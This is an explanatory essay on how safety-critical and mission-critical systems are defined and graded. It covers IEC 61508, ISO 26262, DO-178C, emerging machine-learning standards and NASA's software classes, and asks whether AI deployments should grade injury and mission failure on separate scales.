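# Safety-critical and mission-critical AI systems: should a failed task and a physical injury be graded separately?

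## What do "safety-critical" and "mission-critical" mean?

A critical system is one whose failure has serious consequences. Examples include aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, bank ledgers and spacecraft navigation software. Engineers classify these systems by the kind of loss a failure would cause. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people, and mission-critical if its failure can cause the activity it serves to fail. Both terms are older than modern AI. They matter to AI now because companies use general-purpose models where a failure could cause either kind of loss, and somebody has to decide how much evidence to require before each use goes ahead.

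### The textbook division

Many short definitions of these terms repeat those of Ian Sommerville, a software engineer who wrote the textbook *Software Engineering*. He divides critical systems into three types. The failure of a safety-critical system, such as one that controls a chemical plant, may cause injury, death or serious environmental damage. The failure of a mission-critical system may cause a goal-directed activity to fail. For example, a spacecraft may never arrive if its navigation software fails. The failure of a business-critical system, such as the software that keeps customers' accounts at a bank, may cost the organisation that uses it a very large sum. *Course: Critical Systems Engineering*, the web page for a class Sommerville taught, uses the same three types.

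The goal in "goal-directed" belongs to the people who run the activity, though readers who know the term from AI may take it to be the software's. Navigation software can be mission-critical without having aims of its own. A mission fails when the activity does not reach its goal, whatever the cause.

The tenth edition of the textbook, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Safety-critical systems*, has a stricter test for safety. A safety-critical system should never damage people or its environment, "irrespective of whether or not the system conforms to its specification". So a program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. In *Critical System Properties*, the computer scientist John Rushby (1993) likewise warns that even correct operation can have serious consequences if the requirements were flawed. Safety therefore depends on whether people got hurt, regardless of whether the system achieved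 its goal, which is the test for a mission.

Hinchey and Coyle (2009), in *Evolving Critical Systems*, a technical report from an Irish software research centre, add a fourth type, security-critical, for systems whose failure may expose sensitive data through theft or accident. They also extend business-critical to cover intangible losses such as a damaged reputation. In their example, an online retailer's warehouse software can go down for several hours without much harm, since most orders will still arrive on the promised day, but if the website goes down for as long, customers may leave for a competitor and never come back. They cite an estimate from 2000 that an hour offline cost Amazon $180,000 and a brokerage $6.45 million.

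### One system, several labels

Hinchey and Coyle note that the types overlap, and a well-known failure in London shows how much. On 26 October 1992, the city's ambulance service switched its whole area from manual to computer-aided dispatch at once. The system worked at first, but as demand rose during the day, a complex sequence of events made it nearly useless, and many ambulances went out after severe delays. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight describes this as the failure of a safety-critical system and says there is good reason to believe that people died or were harmed because of it.

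Erskine's *Quality assurance dynamics required in mission critical systems*, a study of the official inquiry and its lessons for project management, calls the same system mission-critical instead, as did the inquiry itself. The inquiry's report, quoted in Gresham College's *Computers, People and the Real World*, noted that the software supplier's work for emergency services had been in administrative systems "rather than mission critical systems such as Command and Control".

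An ambulance dispatch system is both mission-critical and safety-critical, because its goal is to get ambulances to patients in time and patients may die if it fails. It is arguably security-critical too, because it holds callers' addresses and medical complaints. On Hinchey and Coyle's wide definition, the damage a failure does to the service's reputation would also make the system business-critical, even though a public ambulance service has few customers to lose.

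Even in emergency dispatch, task failure and physical injury can occur separately. If the computers go down on a quiet night when nobody in the city is seriously ill, and the staff return to paper and telephones, the system has failed at its task but no one is hurt. The system could also meet every response-time target, and so succeed by the service's own measure, by routing crews down a street where one of them hits and kills a pedestrian. The two failures look like a single problem in dispatch because its mission is to protect life, but most missions have some other aim.

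### Knight's wider definition

Knight defines "safety-critical" differently. In his paper's abstract, a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, harm the environment or cause "significant property damage". In the introduction, he replaces property damage with "substantial economic loss". A little later he gives a broader test, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could lead to consequences that people judge unacceptable.

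He applies the test broadly, counting emergency telephone lines and banking, electricity and water systems as safety-critical. He also counts the software that engineers use to design other things, because an error in a structural analysis program can lead to a flaw in a bridge. He includes private networks that carry only money and information, though he grants that a break-in there would do no physical damage. His examples of safety-critical failures include the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket and the loss of two uncrewed Mars probes, the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. The Orbiter crashed because part of the ground software used the wrong system of units. Under Sommerville's division, that is clearly a mission failure, because nobody was close enough to be injured.

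Knight has a serious reason for defining "safety-critical" so broadly. Engineers who look only for machines that can crush or irradiate people will miss the telephone exchange, and a long loss of emergency calls will certainly kill people. But Sommerville's narrower definition already covers those deaths. Knight's adds loss of property and money, so a reactor and a payments network would get the same label, and the label would no longer show whether people are in danger. Only Sommerville's definition is usable for asking whether injury and mission failure should be graded separately, because Knight's already merges much of the two.

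### How organisations use the words

The term "mission-critical" has also come to cover safety. The University of Michigan's *About Mission Critical Systems & Applications*, guidance for the university's own departments, lists conditions, any one of which makes a system mission-critical. The first is risk to human or research-animal life or safety. Others include damage to research, teaching or healthcare, legal and financial costs, and a serious obstacle to a unit's work within 48 hours of an event. A laboratory system that could kill someone and an office system that could lead to a lawsuit therefore get the same label, which helps determine a system's minimum security requirements. The university also warns that a system may become more critical the longer it stays down.

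*Mission Critical*, an overview from the professional engineering body IEEE, separates the two terms but also lets them overlap. Much as Sommerville does, it ties "mission-critical" to goal-directed activity and to whether the mission can proceed, and it describes safety-critical systems as those subject to rules about physical harm. But it also says the consequences of a mission-critical failure can extend to loss of life, and it lists flight control as an example. Teaching material can be looser still. A Clemson University lecture slide, *Types of System*, classes a fully computer-controlled elevator as mission-critical and a fly-by-wire aircraft as "life critical". The elevator's classification makes sense if the failure leaves it stuck between floors, but much less sense if the failure makes it fall.

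In 1993, Rushby found "a surprising diversity of opinion" about critical systems, and opinions still differ. A label alone is therefore weak evidence of how serious a failure would be. A company that calls a product mission-critical may mean that lives depend on it, or that the company would lose an afternoon's sales if it failed, so readers have to ask which failure the company has in mind.

### The vocabulary of grading

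Safety engineers have more settled terms for the step after labelling, when they work out how bad a failure would be and how much proof to ask for. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm when other conditions are present. In the ambulance control room, an emergency call waiting in the queue with no vehicle assigned is a hazard. It leads to harm only if the caller is gravely ill and nobody notices in time. Severity is how bad the consequence would be, in this case a death. Likelihood is how probable that consequence is, which depends on how often calls get stuck and how often a stuck call is grave. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

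These terms developed around the idea of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed from safety engineering, describes hazards in safety engineering as things that could cause physical, environmental and, increasingly, some psychological harm. A space probe missing its planet does not obviously fit that description.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated property of a system, for example that no emergency call waits unseen for more than a minute, or that the system stays up through the busiest night of the year. An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence and rigour a system needs. Industrial standards have their own names for these grades, such as "safety integrity level", and AI laws have their own categories, such as "safety component".

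A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted the method. Safety engineers work on a safety case from the system's design until its retirement. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases focus too much on release, when a developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument.

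The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" show where safety and the mission can conflict. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state when something breaks. Trains are usually fail-safe, so a fault halts the train and the passengers are late but unhurt. Stopping keeps them safe but disrupts the mission. A fail-operational system has to keep working despite the fault, as an aircraft in flight must. Ambulance dispatch also has to keep working, because stopping would endanger the people who need ambulances.

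### Frontier AI, agents and deployments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A deployment is a model put to a particular use, with particular tools, permissions, users and safeguards. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might search a database, send a message, check the reply and then decide what to do next.

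Feakins and colleagues apply Knight's definition to frontier AI and conclude that such systems are safety-critical "in some deployment contexts". Engineers can label a chemical plant's controller once because it has one job, but a general-purpose model has no fixed job. In the ambulance control room, the same model could draft the monthly report on response times, which a manager reads before it goes anywhere, or work as an agent that takes emergency calls, ranks them and sends out crews. A mistake in the report would take the manager an hour to deal with, while a mistake in dispatch could kill someone. Any grade therefore has to apply to the deployment rather than to the model.

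### One scale or two?

There are two broad ways to grade a deployment by its consequences. One-scale grading ranks a death, a lost spacecraft and a ruined company on the same scale. Knight's definition tends toward this approach. So does a definition of catastrophic harm that Feakins and colleagues quote from work on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and co-authors: "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Two-scale grading grades physical harm and mission failure separately.

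Grading on two scales takes more work than on one, so it is worthwhile only if the scales lead to different decisions. They could do so in two ways, each of which is a separate question.

Grading failed tasks and physical injuries separately would not change whether an ambulance dispatch system needs the strictest assurance, since it ranks near the top under either scheme. Separate grading could matter for deployments where the two losses differ in severity, such as an agent that could wreck a costly project without endangering anybody. Even there, a second scale might change nothing if the single scale already has a high enough level for a wrecked project.

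Safety-critical and mission-critical systems may need different kinds of assurance. Sommerville insists that the methods for critical systems are distinct from those for everyday software, not just stricter, but his comparison leaves open whether the types of critical system differ from each other. A 2008 exam question in the University of Cambridge's *Software Engineering and Design* is more relevant. It asked students for five aspects of analysis and design that are specific to safety-critical software, and how each might be adapted to software on which a whole business depends. The question implies that the precautions carry over with changes, but it is hard to say how large those changes are. IEEE describes 99.999% availability, or roughly five minutes of downtime a year, as a common target for mission-critical systems, but a dispatch system could meet that target every year and still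 send crews to the wrong address.

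## How do engineers decide how much assurance a safety-critical system needs?

Engineers decide how much assurance a system needs by starting from the accidents it could cause. They assess each function separately, because one machine can have functions of very different importance. A car's brakes and radio may share a computer, but a fault in the radio will rarely hurt anyone.

Most industries follow the same five steps, though each has its own standard and vocabulary. For automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an obstacle, engineers first list the hazards, such as braking hard on a clear road or failing to brake when a child steps out. They then judge how bad the consequences of each hazard could be. Based on that judgement, they assign the function a level, which determines what evidence the developers must produce, such as reviews, analyses and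 test results. Finally, someone who did not do the work checks the evidence.

If nobody thinks to list a hazard, it gets no assurance level and nobody collects evidence about it. In aviation, engineers have to analyse the hazards before they develop the system, according to a briefing on the aviation standards by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools.

### IEC 61508 and failure rates

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, and several industries have adapted it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reprints an international technical report, repeats the standard's main definitions. Harm means injury to people, or damage to health, property or the environment. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps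 it there, to protect against a particular hazardous event, such as a trip that shuts off a boiler's burner when the pressure gets too high.

IEC 61508 grades more than injuries, because harm includes property damage such as a wrecked turbine. It still does not cover a spacecraft that misses its planet. The technical report also gives a wider definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would cover the spacecraft. The report treats both definitions as valid for AI but uses only the harm-based one from then on.

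IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. The level limits how often a function may fail dangerously, and engineers measure that in two ways. A boiler trip may sit idle for years, so they look at the chance that it fails when the pressure finally rises. A controller that keeps a turbine below its bursting speed works all the time, so they look at how often it fails per hour. The dividing line is one demand a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, an instrument maker. A wall chart from PR electronics, another instrument maker, gives the limits for both kinds of function:

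| Level | Functions needed rarely: chance of failing on demand | Functions needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. A boiler trip may fail up to one time in ten at SIL 1 and no more than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4. A turbine controller at SIL 4 may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. The limits in the two columns match for a function that a plant needs once a year. If the function fails one time in ten, it will fail about once in ten years, or roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is the SIL 1 limit in the right-hand column.

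For a function that the plant rarely needs, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives a simple formula for the target:

PFD = h / d

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, d is how often the equipment needs the function, and h is the highest tolerable rate of accidents. Suppose a boiler's ordinary controls let the pressure rise dangerously once every two years, and a burst would be tolerable once in 1,000 years. Then d is 0.5 a year and h is 0.001 a year, so the trip's PFD can be at most h/d = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

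The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to choose the tolerable rate, and there may be no good figures for the demand rate. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates both qualitative and quantitative methods. Meeting the numerical target is not enough to achieve a SIL. According to ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, engineers must also show that the hardware can tolerate enough faults and that the design process was careful enough to keep mistakes out.

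The limits apply only to dangerous failures. A trip that shuts down the boiler when nothing is wrong has failed safely, even though the factory has lost a day's production. The SIL puts no limit on how often that happens, so a trip could meet a high SIL and still shut the boiler down too often for it to be useful.

### ISO 26262 and the driver

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D. Below them is QM (quality management), where ordinary good development is enough.

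Engineers find the assurance level by scoring a hazardous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and a higher score means people have less chance of avoiding the harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* stresses that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics.

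None of the three scores estimates how likely the fault is. Exposure measures how often people drive on motorways or in heavy rain, so a buggy program and a perfect one would get the same exposure score.

Once engineers agree on the scores, they look up the level in a grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* prints in full. If no score is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three scores: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Of the 36 possible combinations, half come out as QM and only one as D.

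A fault in the emergency braking could make a car brake at full force on a busy motorway. This could kill people (S3), drivers often use such roads (E4), and neither the driver nor the people in the cars behind can do much to avoid the crash (C3). The function therefore needs level D. The table uses illustrative scores to show how the level falls as the engineers change the design.

| Design | Scores | Level |
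|---|---|---|
| Full braking possible at any speed | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Braking force capped, so most drivers can cope | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| Force capped further, so nearly all drivers can cope | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| Full force, but only in a mode that drivers seldom use | S3, E2, C3 | B |
| Full force, but only at low speed, where injuries would be light | S1, E4, C3 | B |
| Low speed and a tight cap on force | S1, E4, C1 | QM |

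Across these rows, the engineers lower the level by limiting the damage the fault can do, without making the fault any rarer. But a cap on force that prevents hard braking on a clear road also prevents hard braking for the child, and the engineers have to grade that hazard as well.

Engineers use judgement to assign the scores, so two competent teams may reach different levels for similar cars. Jama Software calls its own list of levels for common vehicle systems typical rather than universal, and recommends a guide from the engineering society SAE with worked results for collision hazards. Teams are less likely to disagree about the extremes. Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* explains that brakes that fail at high speed could be D, while a speed display that reads zero from the moment the car starts could be QM, because the driver will notice and can slow down or call a tow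 truck.

ISO 26262 rates severity by injury alone, which is narrower than IEC 61508's definition of harm. An event rated S0 (no injuries) is not assessed further. If a car doesn't start and its owner misses a flight, the car has failed at its basic task, but the failure gets no ASIL because it injured no one.

### DO-178C and its objectives

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a means of compliance, though developers can in principle satisfy regulators in another way. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant that uses DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level. An objective is a specific thing to establish, such as that the source code does what the detailed design requires.

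Engineers take the level from the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Level A is for catastrophic failures, which can destroy the aircraft and kill those on board. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives at each level, and how many of them need an independent check:

| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | With independent check |
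|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C, where it more than doubles. Level A requires much the same work as level B, with only two more objectives, but twelve more objectives need an independent check.

EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, explains that the required assurance level depends on the category of aircraft as well as the severity of a failure. A catastrophic failure calls for level A in a large passenger aircraft but may call only for level C in many light aircraft, even though the pilot dies in both cases. This difference makes sense only if the level also reflects how many people are on board and how much certification a small manufacturer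 can afford.

A EUROCAE working group on lower-risk aviation argues that software is often held to level C when something between C and D would be more justified. It also says that drone makers and start-ups struggle to turn DO-178C's abstract objectives into concrete engineering work. The group is writing a separate standard for these companies and planned to release a draft for consultation in 2026.

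### What a higher level buys

The independent check is the simplest of the extras. According to Ansys, another supplier of engineering software, it means that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. Programmers who have misread a requirement will probably misread it again when they write the test, but a colleague may read it correctly.

At higher levels, engineers must also test the code's structure more thoroughly. For example, a program may allow an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, to open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, so one test with both conditions true is enough for the line that opens the reversers. At level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false, so adding a second test, in the air without reverse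 selected, is enough.

Both of those tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", a mistake that could open the reversers in flight. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they have to change one condition at a time. Selecting reverse while the aircraft is in the air, for instance, would reveal the mistake.

The third extra is traceability, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that are unproven because they have no test, and code that may do something nobody asked for because it has no requirement behind it. TASKING's *DO-178C Certification* lists structural coverage and traceability among the main challenges of the process.

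All of this evidence is about how people worked, even though IEC 61508 sets precise failure rates, because software does not wear out. Engineers can measure how fast a valve corrodes by studying a few hundred valves, but a program with a mistake in it fails whenever the triggering conditions arise and at no other time. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, which can be removed only by changing the design or the way people make or use the product. Developers who knew the triggering conditions could calculate how often the program would fail, but they would then fix the mistake instead.

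Rapita Systems lists a failure rate beside each software level, down to one in a billion flight hours at level A. Those rates are targets for the aircraft's systems. Nobody could run a program for a billion hours before certifying it, and no formula converts 71 objectives into a failure rate. Engineers instead reason that more scrutiny will find more mistakes. That is plausible, but it is an argument about how carefully the program was checked, mostly against requirements that, as Rushby warned, may themselves be flawed.

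### How a protective function lowers the level

The best way to avoid a demanding assurance level is to remove the hazard. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and only then warnings to users. A boiler strong enough to hold any pressure its burner could produce would not need a trip to shut the burner off at high pressure.

When a hazard can't be removed, a separate protective function can provide most of the risk reduction, so the main function needs less assurance. In the boiler example, one burst every 1,000 years was tolerable. If the ordinary controls had to achieve that alone, their dangerous failure rate could be at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. With a trip that fails once in 500 demands, the controls may let the pressure rise dangerously once every two years, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That rate is too high even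 for SIL 1, so the controls need no SIL.

The trip now has to meet SIL 2, but it is much easier to check than the software that runs the boiler because it consists of a pressure sensor, some simple logic and a valve. If the engineers also add a spring-loaded relief valve that fails one time in 20, the trip can be allowed to fail up to one time in 25, so it only has to meet SIL 1.

These calculations hold only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the trip and the relief valve both connect to the boiler through one pipe, and scale blocks that pipe on one demand in 100. The boiler would burst at least once in 200 years on average, five times the tolerable rate, however good the trip and the valve were. Engineers justifying a protective function therefore spend much of their effort looking for things the layers share, such as a power supply, a sensor or a maintenance crew that could make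 the same mistake on each layer.

ISO 26262 allows something similar. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two independent elements, and one may be as low as QM if the other stays at D. A complicated camera system could request emergency braking at QM, for example, while a simple monitor at D cancels any full braking that the radar does not confirm. For unintended braking, only the monitor would need the strictest evidence.

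A protective function also needs a safe state in which to put the equipment. A boiler has one, because it is harmless when cold. But Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. In a fail-operational system such as ambulance dispatch, which must keep running after a fault, a monitor that switches off a faulty agent improves safety only if people are ready to take the calls.

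### Fitting machine learning into the scheme

All three schemes assume that people write down what the software should do and then write code to do it. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples, and a training process sets the model's internal numbers. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, states that people cannot directly understand a complex model's design and cannot trace its low-level details back to what the aircraft needs. Structural coverage also loses most of its value. A typical neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about what it has learned.

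ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), usually known as TR 5469, is the broadest attempt to deal with this. It is the technical report that the Indian bureau reprinted, and it is still current. Its drafters noted that mature safety standards did not cover AI and some explicitly forbade it. Technical reports can only inform, so TR 5469 offers a way to sort uses of AI but sets no requirements.

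TR 5469 classifies AI systems by two criteria. One is how close the AI is to the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system, with A1 for AI that can make decisions automatically and A2 for AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid. At level B, developers use the AI only while building the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs a safety shutdown. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function.

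The other line is how well existing methods fit the technology. Class I technology fits the existing standards. Class II fits them in part, and extra methods can cover the rest. For Class III, the drafters knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. A single product can span the classes. The ordinary code libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A frontier model that ranks emergency calls would probably be Class III at level A1, because nobody can yet list the properties it would need and show that it has them. If engineers isolated the same model completely, it would fall under level D, where the existing standards apply whatever the class.

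A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, says it is to be used with existing safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026.

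The car industry is further along. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO's draft has a section on applying ISO 26262 when developing AI systems and another on how the work connects to the safety of the whole vehicle, so it extends the existing scheme.

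Aviation has moved more cautiously. SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, and its standard (ED-324 at EUROCAE, ARP6983 at SAE) is still a draft. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The target then moved to the third quarter in EUROCAE's annual report, and is now 31 December 2026 on the committee's EUROCAE page.

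The draft presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Engineers must still do the usual hazard assessment, and if the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. The committee says the cap guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. It will affect airliners much more than light aircraft, where level C may be enough even when a failure would be catastrophic. A second edition is to add more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

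The draft also relies more on measurement than DO-178C does. It still has process objectives that grow with the severity of failure, but the committee treats safety in machine learning as a question of whether performance meets set thresholds and how much error is acceptable. Reviewers cannot read a trained model as they would read code, so they have to give more weight to how well it performs, and they again face the difficulty of measuring very rare failures.

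EASA's rules are at a similar stage. It published its first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released broader draft guidance for comment, with additions that include reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

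In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) argues that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may need no qualification. So a model that drafts the ambulance service's monthly report might need little assurance, provided the manager actually checks the figures. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

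EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI systems that assist people or work alongside them and that learn from data, with or without labels. It does not yet cover most frontier models, but according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later.

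## How are mission-critical systems graded, and are the two scales kept apart?

The scales for boilers, cars and aircraft have little or no way to grade the loss of a spacecraft, so organisations that run expensive missions have made their own schemes. These schemes differ on whether to grade injury and mission failure together. NASA partly separates the two, while the European space standards, the US military and US federal agencies each use a single table for both. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, asks a system's stakeholders to list every loss they want to prevent, which can include mission failure.

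### Two missions lost without an injury

Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the two units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Engineers had reused the units' software from the smaller Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value grew too large, and the active unit reported an error and shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

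The main flight computer then read the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened. The sudden turn tore the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system. The routine that failed was meant to align the units before launch and had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The rocket was carrying four scientific satellites, and a common estimate of the loss is $370 million.

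NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. A contractor's ground software reported the push from each thruster firing in pound-force seconds, while the navigators' software expected newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of about 4.5. The errors built up over the nine-month journey, and the orbiter reached Mars at a height of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226, too deep in the atmosphere to survive. The spacecraft cost about $125 million.

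Neither accident hurt anyone, so both would score S0 on the carmakers' scale and need no assurance level. Few people would rely on that scale to decide how carefully to check a rocket's guidance software.

### NASA's pair of grades

NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 (NASA, 2022). Under these rules, every piece of software belongs to one of six classes. The examples in the table come from NASA's online handbook, which explains the classes in detail.

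| Class | Kind of software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | Life support |
| B | Uncrewed spacecraft and large aeronautics vehicles | A probe's guidance and navigation |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft, major research facilities | Control of a wind tunnel |
| D | Basic science, engineering design, research and technology | Control of a small test laboratory |
| E | Design concepts and general-purpose tools | A rough model of a design idea |
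| F | Business and IT | Payroll |

The definitions are based on five factors: how NASA uses the software, how critical the system is to major programmes, how much people depend on it, how complex it is to develop and run, and how much NASA has invested in it. If more than one class seems to fit, the project manager assigns the higher one.

NASA's software classes mostly measure how much NASA would lose if the software failed. Only one of the five factors that determine the class is directly about people, and project cost sometimes outweighs it. For example, software that controls cabin pressure is in class B on an aircraft project with a life-cycle cost above $250 million and in class C on a less expensive one, even though losing cabin pressure would put the crew in the same danger on either aircraft.

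The second scale is a yes-or-no finding of whether software is safety-critical. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) classifies software as safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazardous event, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. Engineers must be able to trace the finding to a hazard analysis, so a mission's importance is not enough by itself to make its software safety-critical.

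Two cases show why NASA might want both grades. An error in navigation software could make an uncrewed $125 million probe miss its planet and be lost for good. That software is in class B, but if such an error endangers nobody, the project has grounds for finding that the software isn't safety-critical. In a small laboratory, software that controls a laser on a test rig could blind a technician in one eye. That software is probably in class D, near the bottom of the engineering classes, but it is safety-critical.

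The two scales are not fully independent, because safety-critical software must be in class D or higher. A program that would otherwise be in class E moves up to D if it controls a hazard, but the rule does not move it above D, however dangerous the hazard is.

Each half of the pair triggers requirements of its own:

| Requirement | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| The developer's organisation has a rating of at least level 3 on CMMI, a scale of how mature its working methods are | Class A |
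| The same, at level 2 or above | Class B, except on low-priority payloads |
| A separate organisation verifies and validates the software | Class A or B software on certain high-ranking projects |
| Developers trace requirements through the design to the code | Class A, B or C |
| Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself | Safety-critical finding |
| No component scores above 15 for complexity, based on the number of independent paths through its code | Safety-critical finding |
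| The software has twelve protective features, such as starting up in a known safe state | Either a safety-critical or a mission-critical system |

The laser rig therefore needs the same tests as level A aviation software, even though its class is low. The probe's software may not need those tests, but its developer needs a CMMI rating, and if the project ranks high enough, an outside organisation must check the work. So NASA asks for different kinds of evidence in the two cases. For safety it looks closely at the code, and for an expensive mission it also looks at who wrote and checked it.

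This difference is weaker evidence for two scales than it seems. NASA could reasonably ask for the same detailed tests on a billion-dollar probe, and a project is free to run them. A misplaced "or" in the code is no less harmful when the risk is mission failure rather than injury. The division may reflect what NASA is willing to pay for more than any difference in how the two kinds of failure arise.

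Both documents are still current. NASA's directives list gives NPR 7150.2D an end date of 8 March 2027 and shows no later revision, and the agency's standards site still offers revision B of the safety standard.

### Where NASA's two grades run together

NASA's two grades are more distinct than its definitions of "safety-critical" and "mission critical", each of which includes part of the other. In the glossary of NPR 7150.2D, "safety-critical" describes anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage "or mission failure". The entry for "mission critical" defines mission success as meeting all the objectives and requirements for performance and safety.

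In practice, projects apply the narrower test based on hazards, but that test is also incomplete, because NASA's safety standard defines a hazard as a condition with the potential to cause harm and doesn't define harm. Whether much of a project's navigation software is safety-critical therefore depends on whether the project counts a wrecked spacecraft as harm or counts only injuries.

The twelve protective features apply to both safety-critical and mission-critical systems, but a note in NASA's rules limits them to components that control, mitigate or contribute to a hazard, and to software that commands hazardous operations. A mission-critical program with no connection to a hazard would therefore need none of them.

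NASA's engineers grade software defects on a single scale. The recommended minimum has four levels: loss of life or of the vehicle, effects on mission success, problems that users can see and work around, and everything else. NASA thus uses two grades to decide how to build software and one to decide how serious a defect is. A single scale is reasonable here, since a team with many defects to fix has to put them in some order.

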